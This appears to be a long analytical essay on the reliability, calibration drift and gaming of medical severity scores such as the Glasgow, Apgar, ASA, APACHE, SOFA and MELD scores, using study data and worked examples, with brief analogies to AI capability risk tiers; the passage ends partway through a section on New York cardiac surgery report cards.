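In *Interrater reliability of Glasgow Coma Scale scores in the emergency department*, Gill, Reiley and Green (2004) had two experienced emergency doctors assess each of 116 adults with altered consciousness. The doctors made their assessments within five minutes of each other, without knowing each other's scores. *Glasgow Coma Scale scoring is often inaccurate* instead asked emergency staff to score ten prepared videos, for which two neurologists had already agreed on the correct scores.

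| Part of the scale | Two doctors gave the same score to a real patient | Staff gave the right score to a video |
|---|---|---|
| Eye opening | 74% | 61% |
| Speech | 55% | 69% |
| Movement | 72% | 60% |
| Total | 32% | 33% |

Speech scores had the most disagreement among raters who examined real patients and the fewest errors among raters who watched videos. This may be because a confused patient might answer one doctor sensibly and mumble at the next, whereas everyone who scores a video sees the same recording. About 9% of the video raters gave scores that do not exist on the scale.

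Two raters agree on the total less often than on any of its parts because a difference on any one part can change the total. If disagreements on the three responses were unrelated, the doctors in the study by Gill and colleagues would have matched on all three for 0.74 × 0.55 × 0.72, or 29%, of patients. Their totals matched slightly more often than that. Disagreements may tend to occur in the same patients, and they can also cancel out. If one doctor gives 3 for eye opening and 4 for speech, and the other gives 4 and 3, both pairs add up to 7.

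The total is the most reliable figure by another measure, the correlation between the two doctors' rankings of the patients. This was 0.86 for the total and between 0.67 and 0.81 for the separate responses. The total has 13 possible values and each response has only four to six, so the total spreads patients out more and a one-point disagreement changes their ranking less. Researchers comparing large groups of patients can tolerate such errors, but they matter to a doctor whose patient is one point from a cut-off. The two doctors differed by two or more points in 6% to 17% of their paired ratings of single responses.

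Agreement is higher in some other settings. In *Interobserver Reliability of Glasgow Coma Scale*, two researchers assessed 202 intensive-care patients with neurological or neurosurgical conditions and agreed on 90% to 96% of scores, including totals. They took their readings within a minute, in a unit where everyone uses the scale constantly.

*Factors influencing the reliability of the Glasgow Coma Scale* (Reith, Synnot and colleagues, 2017) builds on an earlier review in which the same group judged the scale's reliability adequate overall. In the better studies in that review, 77% of kappa values for the total score reached 0.6, compared with 88% to 94% for its three component responses. Only 7 of the review's 52 studies were of good quality.

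### One score, two babies

Raters can agree completely on a total score that hides important information. Doctors have never agreed on how to apply the Apgar score to a baby who is receiving help. One may give two points for breathing because a ventilator is moving the chest well, while another may give none because the baby isn't breathing on its own.

*Neonatal assessment in the delivery room* (Rüdiger, Braun and colleagues, 2015) reports the TEST-Apgar study, which tried to solve this problem by giving each baby two scores. The first rates the usual five signs under stricter definitions, regardless of treatment or prematurity. The second starts at 7 and drops by one point for each of seven treatments the baby receives, such as extra oxygen, a breathing tube or chest compressions. A baby who is doing well without treatment scores 10 for signs and 7 for treatment. A baby who has needed all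 seven treatments and responded well also scores 10 for signs, but 0 for treatment.

The study covered 1,855 babies born before 32 weeks, at 20 intensive care units in 12 countries. Ten minutes after birth, the babies' signs were similar however early they had been born, but the most premature had needed the most treatment to reach that condition. The five-minute scores predicted death around the time of birth with a c-statistic of 0.72 for the signs, 0.74 for the treatments and 0.78 for both together. A doctor decides on each treatment, though, so the treatment score partly reflects local custom.

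The study only tested prediction. Rüdiger and colleagues hoped that stricter definitions would also make raters agree more, but they left that for others to test.

### Six classes of patient

Before surgery, anaesthetists assign each patient to one of six classes of general health defined by the American Society of Anesthesiologists (ASA). They choose the class by a single judgment rather than by adding up scores for separate items. Class II is "mild systemic disease", class III is "severe systemic disease", and class IV is severe disease that constantly threatens life. These short descriptions resemble the ones that AI developers use for capability thresholds.

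*Reliability of the American Society of Anesthesiologists physical status scale* (Sankar, Johnson and colleagues, 2014) compared the class that 10,864 patients received at a Toronto clinic before surgery with the class they received in the operating theatre. The two matched for 67% of patients and were within one class for 98.6%. The weighted kappa, which gives partial credit for near misses, was 0.61. The unweighted kappa calculated from the same figures is about 0.45. Agreement was weaker for class IV, where it mattered most. Of the 627 patients whom the clinic put in that class, only 323 received the same class in theatre, and nearly all the rest received class III.

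Even this result may overstate agreement, because the anaesthetist in theatre could see the earlier class and was occasionally the same person who had assigned it. But anaesthetists received extra pay for class III and IV patients in theatre and not in the clinic, which may have created some disagreement. Sankar and colleagues call their result moderate, while Heal and colleagues call almost the same value good. These labels are conventions. Sankar and colleagues also cite a recommendation that a measure should reach 0.90 before anyone relies on it for individual patients.

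Researchers blame part of the disagreement on the wording of the ASA classes. There is no class for moderate disease, so anaesthetists must place a patient whose diabetes is neither mild nor severe in a class that doesn't fit. They also have no rule for how to count old age or sudden injuries. *How well do pediatric anesthesiologists agree when assigning ASA physical status classifications* (Burgoyne, Smeltzer and colleagues, 2007) found that anaesthetists gave one hypothetical child with severe injuries five different classes, and suggested that the rules should say whether a new injury counts.

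The rater's specialty can matter even more. Knuf, Maani and Cummings (2018), in *Clinical agreement in the American Society of Anesthesiologists physical status classification*, compared classes from the records of real patients. Kappa was 0.86 between two ratings by anaesthesia staff, but only about 0.16 between either of those and ratings by internal medicine doctors. A hospital that let both specialties assign the class would in effect be using two different scales.

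### What improved agreement

Training has the most support. Most of the studies that examined its effect on the Glasgow scale found that it helped, and Reith and colleagues recommend it along with a standard way of doing the assessment. The kind of stimulus matters, for example, because a patient who ignores a gentle pinch may respond to a harder one, so two nurses who pinch differently may give the same patient different scores.

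Having written descriptions at hand also seems to help. In a randomized trial, emergency staff scored the Glasgow total more accurately with a reference card. The results of Tuttle and colleagues fit this, though their study had no comparison group rating the same babies without the criteria.

The evidence on written examples for the ASA classes is less clear. Hurwitz, Simon and colleagues (2017) explain that the society approved a set of examples in 2014 because anaesthetists were using the classes inconsistently. Agreement between surgeons and anaesthetists who classified the same patients after that date was still only 0.53 (kappa). *Improvement in Accuracy and Concordance of American Society of Anesthesiologist's Physical Status*, by contrast, reports better accuracy and agreement over 11 years, using patients' body mass index as a check. However, body weight is an easy case because an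 example can specify it with a number.

Reporting the items separately avoids the extra disagreement that comes with the total and shows where raters differ, though it does not make anyone a better rater. The Glasgow scale's website, in *Frequently Asked Questions*, advises clinicians to "Use the Scale, not the Score".

Experience does not reliably improve agreement between clinicians. Reith and colleagues found conflicting results on whether experienced observers agree more on the Glasgow scale, and no clear effect of profession. O'Donnell and colleagues found no sign that the gap between video and delivery-room scores differed much between groups of staff. Decades of familiarity did little to improve agreement on the ASA classes in Hong Kong, where *The ASA Physical Status Classification* reported kappas of 0.21 to 0.4 and a pattern of disagreement similar to that of 20 years before.

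Training about skin colour remains largely untested. Fair and colleagues describe a British survey in which only 5 of 55 midwives and students had received specific training in caring for Black and minority ethnic mothers and babies. After a course, 98% intended to change how they worked, but nobody measured whether their scores for babies then agreed more closely.

### What video and written cases leave out

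A written case lists the patient's signs, so it tests only whether raters apply the scale in the same way. With a video, raters must also spot the signs themselves, but they can't touch the baby and, in some studies, can't hear anything. They also have nothing else to do, whereas the person giving the score in a delivery room may be holding the oxygen mask.

These differences can raise or lower agreement. Studies of the ASA classes that used written cases mostly found kappas of 0.4 or less, well below the Toronto figure. Sankar and colleagues suggest that anaesthetists agreed more in practice partly because they could question and examine the patient. Video and written cases may therefore exaggerate disagreement for some scores and understate it for others.

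Having two raters score a patient at the bedside is closer to ordinary practice, but the patient may change between ratings. Heal and colleagues give the example of a child who was settled for one nurse but upset for the other after a blood pressure measurement, in which case both nurses may be right. Some of the nurses also felt that being watched changed how they behaved. The researchers calculated the totals by computer afterwards, so their figure for agreement on the total excludes any mistakes a busy nurse would make in adding up the points.

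## Changes in a score's meaning: the long-run patient records

A patient in 1985 and a patient in 2025 can have the same measurements and the same APACHE II score of 20 but different risks of death. Researchers detect such changes with registries, which are databases that collect the same details about every patient from many hospitals, including whether the patient survived. A score has calibration drift when its predicted deaths gradually stop matching actual deaths because patients, care or data recording have changed.

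### Fourteen deaths instead of twenty

Suppose an equation fitted to old records predicts 20 deaths per 100 patients. Care then improves everywhere, and only 14 die. The standardized mortality ratio for the whole country is 14/20, or 0.70, and every hospital may now look better than expected. Here are three imaginary hospitals whose patients are equally ill:

| Hospital | Deaths per 100 patients | Ratio with the old equation | Ratio with 14 deaths expected |
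|---|---|---|---|
| A | 10 | 0.50 | 0.71 |
| B | 14 | 0.70 | 1.00 |
| C | 18 | 0.90 | 1.29 |

Hospital C has 29% more deaths than the average hospital but 10% fewer than the score's old equation predicts. The equation still ranks the hospitals correctly, but it misleads anyone who takes fewer deaths than predicted as a sign of good care.

Analysts can correct this by leaving the points alone and refitting the equation that turns them into a risk. In the simplest case, they multiply every patient's odds of death by the same factor. A 20% risk is odds of 0.25 (20/80) and a 14% risk is odds of 0.163 (14/86), so the factor is 0.65. A patient whose predicted risk was 50% (odds of 1) now has odds of 0.65, which is a risk of 39%. Every patient's risk falls, but the c-statistic stays the same because the patients' ranking doesn't change.

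### APACHE and SAPS II

Intensive care records show that as severity scores aged, their discrimination held steady but their calibration worsened. *Acute Physiology and Chronic Health Evaluation (APACHE) IV* (2006) used 110,558 admissions to 104 American units in 2002 and 2003. Its developers fitted a new equation to 60% of the patients and tested it on the rest, where the c-statistic was 0.88. On the same test patients, they also tried two versions of the previous equation, APACHE III, one 7 years old and the other 14. Discrimination had hardly changed, but both versions predicted too many deaths, the older one by more. The old predictions were still accurate for some diagnoses, but for others they seemed not to reflect a change in treatment.

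Zimmerman (2013) calls this overprediction "model fade" and cites falling death rates in several countries, including a 13.4% drop in England between 1998 and 2006. In American intensive care units, hospital mortality fell by about 35% between 1988 and 2012, even though patients became older and sicker.

SAPS II, a similar score from the early 1990s, has become less accurate in much the same way. According to *Predictive Performance of the Simplified Acute Physiology Score (SAPS) II*, studies have generally found that it still discriminates well but predicts too many deaths. Discrimination was also slightly worse among the paper's more recent patients, so refitting the equation may not restore all of the lost accuracy.

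Most checks of a score use a single batch of patients, which cannot reveal a trend. *Effect of changes over time in the performance of a customized SAPS-II* (2012) used all 12,143 patients aged 80 or over who entered intensive care at 21 Dutch hospitals between January 2004 and July 2009, split into 30 parts of about 400 each, to examine how changes in the model's performance would affect judgments about the quality of care. The model was a version of SAPS II that researchers had already recalibrated for very old patients, but even recently recalibrated models need monitoring. *Development and validation of the predictive risk of death model*, which recalibrated a version of APACHE III for Japan, warns that calibration deteriorates early and recommends periodic updates.

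A mismatch between predicted and actual deaths can have causes other than drift. *Characteristics and outcomes of patients admitted to adult intensive care units* found fewer deaths in Hong Kong's public hospitals between 2008 and 2018 than APACHE IV predicted, at every level of severity. The c-statistic stayed between 0.883 and 0.897. The equation was built on American patients and may never have fitted Hong Kong's. The error can also go the other way. *Contemporary validation of a SAPS 3 customized version* found that the standard equation for SAPS 3, the successor to SAPS II, predicted too few deaths in Brazil and Uruguay, which could make a hospital there look worse than it was.

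### SOFA after thirty years

The Sequential Organ Failure Assessment (SOFA) gives 0 to 4 points to each of six organ systems, for a total of 0 to 24. European intensive-care doctors drafted it in 1994 and published it in 1996. Moreno, Rhodes and colleagues write in *Rationale and Methodological Approach Underlying the Development of the Sequential Organ Failure* that its original purpose was to describe organ dysfunction in a way that staff can count and repeat from day to day. Predicting death was not the main aim. Hospitals have since used SOFA for other purposes, including plans for rationing care in a pandemic.

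The categories of a purely descriptive score can go out of date, even though it has no predicted risk that could drift. SOFA gave 2 points for circulation mainly to patients on low-dose dopamine, a drug that raises blood pressure. *Does SOFA-2 improve mortality prediction in sepsis?* explains that doctors have since replaced it with drugs such as norepinephrine, for which the old rules gave at least 3 points. As a result, only 0.9% of patients were in the 2-point category.

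*Development and Validation of the Sequential Organ Failure Assessment (SOFA)-2 Score* (Ranzani, Singer and colleagues, 2025) describes how researchers revised the SOFA score. A panel of 60 experts proposed new definitions, which the researchers tested on 2.1 million intensive-care patients. After a further vote, they tested the final score on another 1.2 million. The patients came from 1,319 units in nine countries between 2014 and 2023, and 8.1% of them died in intensive care.

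SOFA-2 keeps the six organ systems and the range of 0 to 24. A low dose of norepinephrine now earns 2 points, and 8.9% of patients are in that category. The score also counts newer forms of breathing support and machines that add oxygen to the blood outside the body. Some cut-offs have moved. For example, the lung score is based on the oxygen pressure in the blood divided by the fraction of oxygen in the air the patient breathes. Patients used to get the first point below 400 and now get it at 300 or less, so a patient at 350 loses a point with no change in the lungs.

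The developers considered adding the gut and the immune system but rejected both. The proposed gut score was not associated with death among 406,469 Austrian patients. Patients with low or high white-cell counts died more often, but the panel decided that the counts did not properly represent immune failure. When expert judgment and the data conflicted, the rules put a faithful description of organ failure ahead of better prediction.

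SOFA-2 predicted death in intensive care only slightly better than the original, with c-statistics of 0.79 and 0.77 and overlapping margins of error. But many patients' scores changed substantially. Among 289,000 American patients, 49% had the same total under both versions, 40% had a lower one (typically by 3 points) and 11% had a higher one (typically by 2). *Patient-level reclassification and discordance between SOFA and SOFA-2* notes that the relation between the two totals is still unclear. Hospitals therefore can't convert their old records by subtracting a fixed number of points.

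The change may affect diagnoses as well as records. *An exploratory study evaluating the predictive capacity of the CALLY index* explains that doctors identify sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection, partly by a rise of at least 2 SOFA points. Counting points differently can therefore change who is diagnosed, although early studies of patients with sepsis found similar distributions of scores under both versions.

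*Predictive validity of daily sequential organ failure assessment (SOFA)-2 score* objects to the choice of outcome, death in intensive care, which depends partly on when a unit discharges its patients. A patient who moves to an ordinary ward and dies there the next day counts as a survivor, so the new cut-offs may partly reflect the discharge habits of the units that supplied the data.

### Stage migration

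Better tests can make survival rates improve in every category of patient without helping anyone. Suppose doctors sort 100 people with cancer by whether it has spread. In ten of them, the cancer has spread but the available scans can't detect it, so doctors put them in the "early" group. With a better scanner, doctors detect the spread and move those ten to the "advanced" group. Four of the ten survive whichever group they are in.

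| Group | Survivors with the old scanner | Survivors with the new scanner |
|---|---|---|
| Early | 44 of 60 (73%) | 40 of 50 (80%) |
| Advanced | 8 of 40 (20%) | 12 of 50 (24%) |
| Everyone | 52 of 100 | 52 of 100 |

The ten patients were the worst cases in the early group but are healthier than most of the advanced group, so moving them improves both groups' results. *The Will Rogers Phenomenon* (Feinstein, Sosin and Wells, 1985) named the effect after an American comedian's joke that migrants from Oklahoma to California had raised the average intelligence of both states.

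*The Will Rogers phenomenon* compared lung cancer patients first treated in 1977 with patients treated at the same hospitals between 1953 and 1964. Six-month survival was higher for the later patients in each of the three main stages. New kinds of imaging had revealed spread that would earlier have gone unnoticed, which moved some of these patients into more advanced stages. Survival had also risen overall, which moving patients between stages cannot explain. The new tests had caught the disease sooner, so the six months started at an earlier point in the illness. When Feinstein and colleagues grouped the patients by symptoms, which don't depend on imaging, survival in the two periods was similar.

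Other cancers show related effects. *Clinical Stage Migration and Survival for Renal Cell Carcinoma* attributes an apparent rise in kidney cancer survival since the 1980s to a shift towards early-stage diagnoses. *Prostate Cancer and the Will Rogers Phenomenon* (2005) points out that patients can also change category because specialists reinterpret a grading scheme.

The same thing could happen to AI risk tiers. If better elicitation moved borderline models into a higher tier, the models in both tiers would be less dangerous on average. Incidents per model could then fall in both tiers even though no model had become safer.

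### New editions of the injury scale

The Abbreviated Injury Scale rates each injury from 1 (minor) to 6 (unsurvivable). To get a patient's Injury Severity Score, coders take the worst injury in each of the three worst-hit body regions, square the ratings and add them. Hospitals commonly define major trauma as a score of 16 or more, a cut-off from the 1980s.

The scale's makers revise the ratings as treatment improves. The 1998 edition gives a small bleed between the brain and its outer covering a rating of 4. A patient with no other injury scores 4², or 16, and counts as major trauma. The 2008 edition gives a bleed thinner than 6 mm a rating of 3, so the same patient would score 3², or 9, and would not count as major trauma.

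Hsu, Wu and colleagues (2019), in *Impact of Adapting the Abbreviated Injury Scale (AIS)-2005 from AIS-1998*, measured the effect of changing editions at a Taiwanese hospital where specialists had coded the same 7,520 patients under both. Under the 1998 edition, 1,276 patients had major trauma, and 9.1% of them died. Under the 2005 edition, only 733 did, and their mortality was 15.4%. Anyone who compared the hospital's figures before and after a switch might have wrongly concluded that its care had become much worse.

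Their data also contain stage migration in reverse. The share of patients who went to intensive care was higher under the new edition at every level of severity:

| Injury Severity Score | 1998 edition | 2005 edition |
|---|---|---|
| Under 16 | 10.4% | 13.8% |
| 16 to 24 | 67.0% | 85.2% |
| Over 24 | 92.6% | 98.1% |
| All patients | 21.2% | 21.2% |

Patients who moved to a lower severity level had mostly been among the less ill in their old group, but they were sicker than most patients in their new one.

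A revision can have a large effect even if it alters few ratings. Palmer and Franklyn (2011), in *Assessment of the effects and limitations of the 1998 to 2008 Abbreviated*, converted the records of 32,134 patients in the Australian state of Victoria from the 1998 edition to the 2008 one. Only 4.5% of the injuries listed in the 1998 edition had a lower rating in the 2008 edition, but they made up 12.7% of the injuries in the records. The number of patients with a score of 16 or more fell by 30.3%. Victoria's broader definition of major trauma also includes patients who die, need urgent surgery or spend more than a day on a ventilator in intensive care. The number of patients who met that definition fell by only 17.3%, because these additional criteria don't depend on the edition used.

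In the Netherlands, a new edition made a quality measure look better. Officials track the share of major trauma patients who go directly to a specialist centre. *The definition of major trauma using different revisions of the abbreviated injury* (Van Ditshuizen, Sewalt and colleagues, 2021) reports that in one region this share rose from 56% in 2013–2014 to 70% in 2015–2016. Between the two periods, the region had switched from the 1998 edition to the 2008 one. A cut-off of 11 in the new edition selects patients with about the same mortality as 16 did in the old one. With the cut-off at 11, the share in 2015–2016 was 54%.

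### Apgar scores across Europe

A score's meaning can also differ between places that use the same written rules. In *Can the Apgar Score be Used for International Comparisons of Newborn Health?*, Siddiqui, Cuttini and colleagues collected five-minute Apgar scores for 2.2 million births in 23 European countries or regions in 2010. Staff in France gave a perfect 10 about ten times as often as staff in Latvia. In Scotland, 76.3% of newborns scored 9 and 18.7% scored 10.

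Countries that gave more 10s relative to 9s also tended to report fewer scores below 7, which suggests that lenient scoring extends from healthy babies to sick ones, where it probably matters more. The share of babies scoring below 7 ranged from 0.3% to 2.4% across countries and had practically no correlation with deaths in the first four weeks (−0.06).

Comparing each country with its own past worked better. Countries with more low Apgar scores in 2004 also had more in 2010, so scoring habits seem to be stable, and their effect largely cancels out when analysts look only at the change. Changes in the share of low scores correlated with changes in newborn deaths at 0.56. This figure is based on 19 countries and regions, and without the two smallest it falls to 0.44, which could be chance. Siddiqui and colleagues advise against ranking countries by Apgar scores but think that national trends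 deserve further study.

### Telling the causes apart

A gap between expected and actual results can have several causes, and each calls for a different check.

| Cause | Typical sign | Check |
|---|---|---|
| Better care | Fewer deaths than predicted | Compare similar patients whose condition staff recorded in the same way |
| Different patients | More or fewer deaths than predicted | Adjust for age, diagnosis and reasons for admission |
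| Better detection | Results improve within categories more than overall | Regroup patients by something the new test can't affect |
| Changed definitions | A sudden jump when the new rules start | Score the same patients under both sets of rules |

The effect of changed definitions is the easiest to isolate, because coders can apply two editions to one set of records, as they did in Taiwan. The effects of better care and different patients are much harder to separate, because analysts need a severity score to tell whether patients have become sicker, and that score may itself be drifting. In a Brazilian intensive care unit with 3,333 admissions, *Feasibility of transitioning from APACHE II to SAPS III as prognostic model* found that APACHE II scores fell while SAPS 3 scores rose, so whether patients appeared to be getting sicker depended on which score was used. When staff record patients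 as more ill because the hospital gains from it, deaths also fall below the prediction, as they do when care improves.

The evidence that intensive care really improved is still fairly good. Death rates fell in several countries, and *Predictive Performance of the Simplified Acute Physiology Score (SAPS) II* cites studies in which they fell even after adjustment for risk factors and patient mix.

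### Recalibration and comparison over time

Anyone who uses a predicted risk to judge hospitals needs to recalibrate it regularly, as large registries already do. APACHE III's developers refitted its equation several times and built APACHE IV only when refitting no longer worked well enough.

But recalibration hides progress. If a registry refits its equation every year, the national ratio is always about 1.00. A hospital with a ratio of 1.00 that cuts its deaths from 20 per 100 patients to 14, while all the others do the same, still has a ratio of 1.00. Analysts can avoid this by running two equations on the same data, a refitted one to compare hospitals this year and an old, unchanged one to measure how much all of them have improved. The second comparison works only if hospitals still record patient data in the same way.

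This works because refitting does not change the points. *Mortality prediction using SAPS II* similarly advises that French hospitals can keep using the original score to grade how ill patients are but need an expanded version to compare units. Changing the items or their cut-offs is more disruptive, because the old and new points no longer measure quite the same thing. Conversion tables help only partly; in Victoria, a third of the patients had at least one injury with no equivalent in the official table. Van Ditshuizen and colleagues regard adjusted cut-offs as an important but temporary measure.

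Keeping the original measurements is a better safeguard. Ranzani and colleagues could calculate both versions of SOFA for the same patients because the databases held blood results and drug doses as well as totals. In Victoria, coders had sometimes noted a bleed's thickness in free text, and those notes let Palmer and Franklyn correct the converted code for 9% of bleeds between the brain and its outer covering.

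AI developers who revise a capability threshold could in principle do better than this by retesting an old model under both the old and new definitions. Recalibration would be much harder, because they have no equivalent of a death count to compare with predictions.

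## Score inflation: evidence from policy changes

Score inflation is a rise in recorded scores without a matching rise in what they should measure. It usually benefits someone, whereas calibration can drift even when nobody gains from it. A higher severity score can get a patient an organ sooner, earn an insurer more money or improve a surgeon's place in a published ranking.

People who inflate scores have reason to hide it, so researchers look at what happens when the rules change. Patients are about as ill the day after a reform as the day before, so if the records change abruptly, the new rules are a likelier cause than the patients' health. Economists call this a natural experiment because the reform can serve as a test even though nobody designed it as one.

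The comparison can still mislead if another reform or an epidemic arrives in the same months, a trend was already under way, or the new rules change who joins a waiting list. Adding a second group that the reform affected less helps. Even then, the records show only how behaviour changed, not what any doctor intended.

Suppose a hospital starts earning more for each patient with kidney failure. Its staff might record cases they used to leave out (fuller honest recording), record kidney failure in patients whose kidneys are only slightly impaired (relabelling), or put borderline patients on dialysis because it counts as proof of kidney failure (changing treatment to qualify). All three raise the hospital's average score. Honest recording makes the scores more accurate, while relabelling makes them less accurate. When treatment changes, every entry in the record may be true, but some patients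 have had a procedure they didn't need.

### Beds in intensive care

Until 2002, patients in the United States who were waiting for a liver could move up the queue by entering intensive care. Snyder explains in *Gaming the Liver Transplant Market* that they went ahead of everyone in their local area who was not in intensive care, regardless of how ill they were. According to press reports he cites, some of these patients at the University of Illinois spent weekends at home, and one was having dinner in a restaurant when he heard there was a liver for him. Medicare, the public insurer for older Americans, eventually fined the university $2 million.

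On 1 March 2002, being in intensive care stopped counting towards a patient's priority for a liver transplant. The share of transplant patients who came from intensive care fell from 24.4% in the year before to 13.4% in the year after, although the average patient was slightly sicker, judging by blood tests. Snyder compared areas that had a single transplant centre with areas where several centres competed for the same livers.

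| Transplant centres in the area | From intensive care, year before | From intensive care, year after | Fall |
|---|---|---|---|
| One | 13.8% | 10.4% | 3.4 points |
| More than one | 26.8% | 14.1% | 12.7 points |

A national change in medical practice should have affected both kinds of area about equally, so the extra fall of about 9 points suggests that centres had been using intensive care to compete. This assumes that the two kinds of area would otherwise have changed by similar amounts, but the result remained when Snyder allowed for different local trends and for how scarce livers were. Where centres competed, patients who came from intensive care after the reform were also much sicker than those who came from it before, so doctors seem to have stopped sending healthier patients there.

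Snyder found no evidence that livers had been going to the wrong people. If two rival centres both put their sickest patients in intensive care, those patients keep their order in the queue, and the main waste is the unnecessary use of intensive care beds. Inflation can therefore ruin a score's calibration but leave its discrimination nearly intact, if everyone inflates equally.

Hospital records alone may not show whether a patient really occupied an intensive care bed, which is a change in treatment, or had only a change of label, like the man in the restaurant.

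### Three blood tests

The new rules ranked patients by the Model for End-Stage Liver Disease (MELD), which predicts death within three months. It uses bilirubin, a waste product that builds up when the liver fails; INR, a measure of how slowly blood clots; and creatinine, which rises when the kidneys fail. *Model for End Stage Liver Disease (MELD) Score* gives the original formula, with bilirubin and creatinine in milligrams per decilitre:

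MELD = 3.78 × ln(bilirubin) + 11.2 × ln(INR) + 9.57 × ln(creatinine) + 6.43

Here ln is the natural logarithm, so doubling a value always adds the same number of points. Any value below 1 counts as 1, and creatinine above 4.0 counts as 4.0. Take a patient with a bilirubin of 3.0, an INR of 1.8 and a creatinine of 1.5:

| Test | Calculation | Points |
|---|---|---|
| Bilirubin | 3.78 × 1.099 | 4.15 |
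| INR | 11.2 × 0.588 | 6.58 |
| Creatinine | 9.57 × 0.405 | 3.88 |
| Constant | | 6.43 |
| Total | | 21.04, rounded to 21 |

These inputs are harder to manipulate than a decision about where to place a patient, but treatment can still change them. *Experiences from six years of quality assured Model of End Stage Liver* explains that the score sets creatinine to 4.0 for patients who have had two dialysis sessions within a week, because dialysis lowers the measured value. The rule is sensible, since patients on dialysis are usually very ill, but it would raise this patient's score from 21 to 30 without any change in the liver.

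*Results of the first year of the new liver allocation plan* (Freeman, Wiesner and colleagues, 2004) compared the years before and after the switch. The death rate on the waiting list fell by 3.5%, which could be chance (one-sided P = 0.076). Transplants rose by 10.2%, which could by itself have reduced deaths. New registrations fell by 12%, with the largest drop among patients with low scores. The old system had given heavy weight to time on the list, so doctors had a reason to register patients early. The reform seems to have removed that incentive without doing visible harm, but its first year is weak evidence that it saved lives.

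### Exception points

Some patients, such as those with a growing liver tumour, may urgently need a new liver even though their blood test results are nearly normal. American rules therefore let doctors request exception points, which replace the laboratory score with a higher one. A presentation by Heimbach describes a "MELD elevator", in which most standard exceptions used to start at 22 points and rise every three months, to 25, 28, 29, 31 and beyond, even if the patient had not become sicker.

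Exceptions can raise the score that other patients need to get a transplant. Suppose there are five livers and six patients with laboratory scores of 30, 28, 26, 24, 22 and 20. The five patients with the highest scores get the livers, and the median score at transplant is 26. If two cancer patients join the list with laboratory scores of 10 but exception scores of 29, the livers go to patients with scores of 30, 29, 29, 28 and 26. The median rises to 29 although nobody is sicker, and the patients with scores of 24 and 22 no longer get livers.

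*Excess mortality on the liver transplant waiting list* (Northup, Intagliata and colleagues, 2015) covered 78,595 adults on the list between 2005 and 2012, of whom 27% had exceptions. Of the candidates with liver cancer exceptions, 79% received a transplant and 4.5% died waiting, compared with 41% and 24.6% of the others. The share of liver cancer exceptions was the strongest independent predictor of a region's typical score at transplant. Northup and colleagues concluded that exceptions were largely responsible for the steady rise in those scores, which they called "MELD inflation".

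The gap in deaths doesn't prove that the cancer patients were less ill, because patients who get a liver quickly spend less time at risk of dying on the list. Ahn, Kwong and colleagues (2024), in *Association of Non-Standardized MELD Score Exceptions with Waitlist Mortality in Adult Liver*, tested urgency more directly for exceptions outside the standard categories. Among 60,322 candidates, 17% had such an exception at least once, and it raised their average score from 11.9 to 23.9. The raised scores predicted deaths less well than the laboratory scores, with a c-statistic of 0.857 compared with 0.889. They should have predicted deaths better if doctors had been correcting real underestimates.

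A later reform let researchers test whether exceptions were driving up scores. In October 2015 the national transplant network capped liver cancer exceptions and delayed them by six months. Schladt, Snyder and colleagues (2018), in *Is Percentage Exception at Transplant a Driver of MELD Inflation?*, found that the national share of transplants with exceptions and the median score at transplant had risen together between 2006 and 2015 (r² = 0.95). After the reform the share fell sharply, but the median score in 2017 was the same as in 2013. They concluded that exceptions did not seem to be driving the rise in scores.

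They suggest better care before transplant as another possible cause. Deaths among active candidates with scores of 35 or more fell from 643.5 per 100 patient-years of waiting in 2006 to 339.8 in 2016, so more very ill patients were surviving long enough to get a liver. But their test is also flawed, because in 2016 the network added blood sodium to the formula, which gives extra points to many patients with low sodium. That could have raised scores at the same time as the fall in exceptions lowered them. Northup and colleagues probably claimed too much from a correlation, but two years of data after the cap are not enough to rule out their explanation.

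Even if the claim of "MELD inflation" is right, such inflation differs from relabelling. The blood tests and cancer diagnoses may all have been accurate, but the rules gave some patients scores that did not match their risk of death.

### Balloon pumps

In the United States, patients waiting for a heart transplant are ranked in tiers, not by a continuous score. There were two tiers in 1988, three in 1998 and six since October 2018, according to *Inconsistent values and algorithmic fairness*. *Bridging Over Troubled Waters* reports that before the 2018 change, the top tier had come to hold too many patients whose urgency differed widely, and doctors were increasingly relying on exception requests.

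The tiers depend heavily on a patient's treatment. *Recent advances in heart transplantation* describes a proposed version in which one kind of ECMO, a machine that pumps and oxygenates blood outside the body, qualifies a patient for tier 1. In the same version, a balloon pump threaded into the main artery to help the heart qualifies a patient for tier 2. *Outcomes of extracorporeal membrane oxygenation following the 2018 adult heart allocation policy* notes that patients stable on a long-term implanted pump lost priority. Use of implanted pumps on the waiting list then fell, and use of temporary devices rose.

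*Waitlist mortality and post transplant survival amongst non-extracorporeal membrane oxygenation high-urgency heart* compared high-urgency patients who were not on ECMO before and after the change:

| | July 2014 to July 2018 | January 2019 to January 2023 |
|---|---|---|
| On a balloon pump | 12% | 42% |
| On drugs that strengthen the heartbeat | 39% | 47% |
| High blood pressure in the lungs | 65% | 67% |
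| Time on the list | 71 days | 19 days |
| Died waiting | 19% | 7% |
| Alive three years after transplant | 86% | 85% |

Balloon pump use more than tripled, while high blood pressure in the lungs, for which the new rules created no incentive, hardly changed. This suggests that doctors changed treatment so that patients would qualify for high-urgency status. However, the study selected patients by urgency tier, so some of the increase may have come from the new rules moving other kinds of patients out of the high-urgency group. Waiting times fell by 73% and deaths by 63%, so shorter waits could explain the entire fall in deaths.

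Patients with stiff or thickened heart muscle, or with heart defects from birth, provide better evidence. *Impact of the new heart allocation policy on patients with restrictive, hypertrophic* found that most of them joined the list in tier 4 but tended to be in tier 2 by the time of transplant. They seem to have moved up because doctors gave them balloon pumps, even though such interventions generally don't help many of these patients. The new rules included exceptions for their diseases, but doctors apparently used the pumps instead.

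Patients got hearts faster after the reform, and survival after transplant held steady, so the evidence above doesn't show that the reform failed. *Survival trends in heart transplant patients supported on ECMO and IABP* found that survival 1,000 days after transplant among patients who had been on ECMO rose from 71.1% to 81.0% between its earlier and later periods. The rise might reflect better care or doctors using ECMO on patients who were less ill, and the survival figures alone can't distinguish between these explanations.

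A tier that depends on treatment is always open to inflation, because whoever chooses the treatment also chooses the tier. AI risk tiers mostly avoid this problem because they depend on what a model can do, not on which safeguards the developer has already installed.

### Published death rates and insurance payments

Around 1990, New York State began publishing death rates after coronary bypass surgery, first for hospitals and then for individual surgeons. Analysts adjusted the rates for risk factors reported by the surgeons' own hospitals, so a death counted for less if the patient was recorded as sicker. *Report Cards on Cardiac Surgeons*, published by Jesse Green and Neil Wintfeld in 1995, found that the share of bypass patients recorded as having chronic lung disease rose from 6.9% to 17.4% between 1989 and 1991, and the share with heart failure from 1.7% to 7.6%. These increases are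 too large to be explained by worsening health alone over two years.

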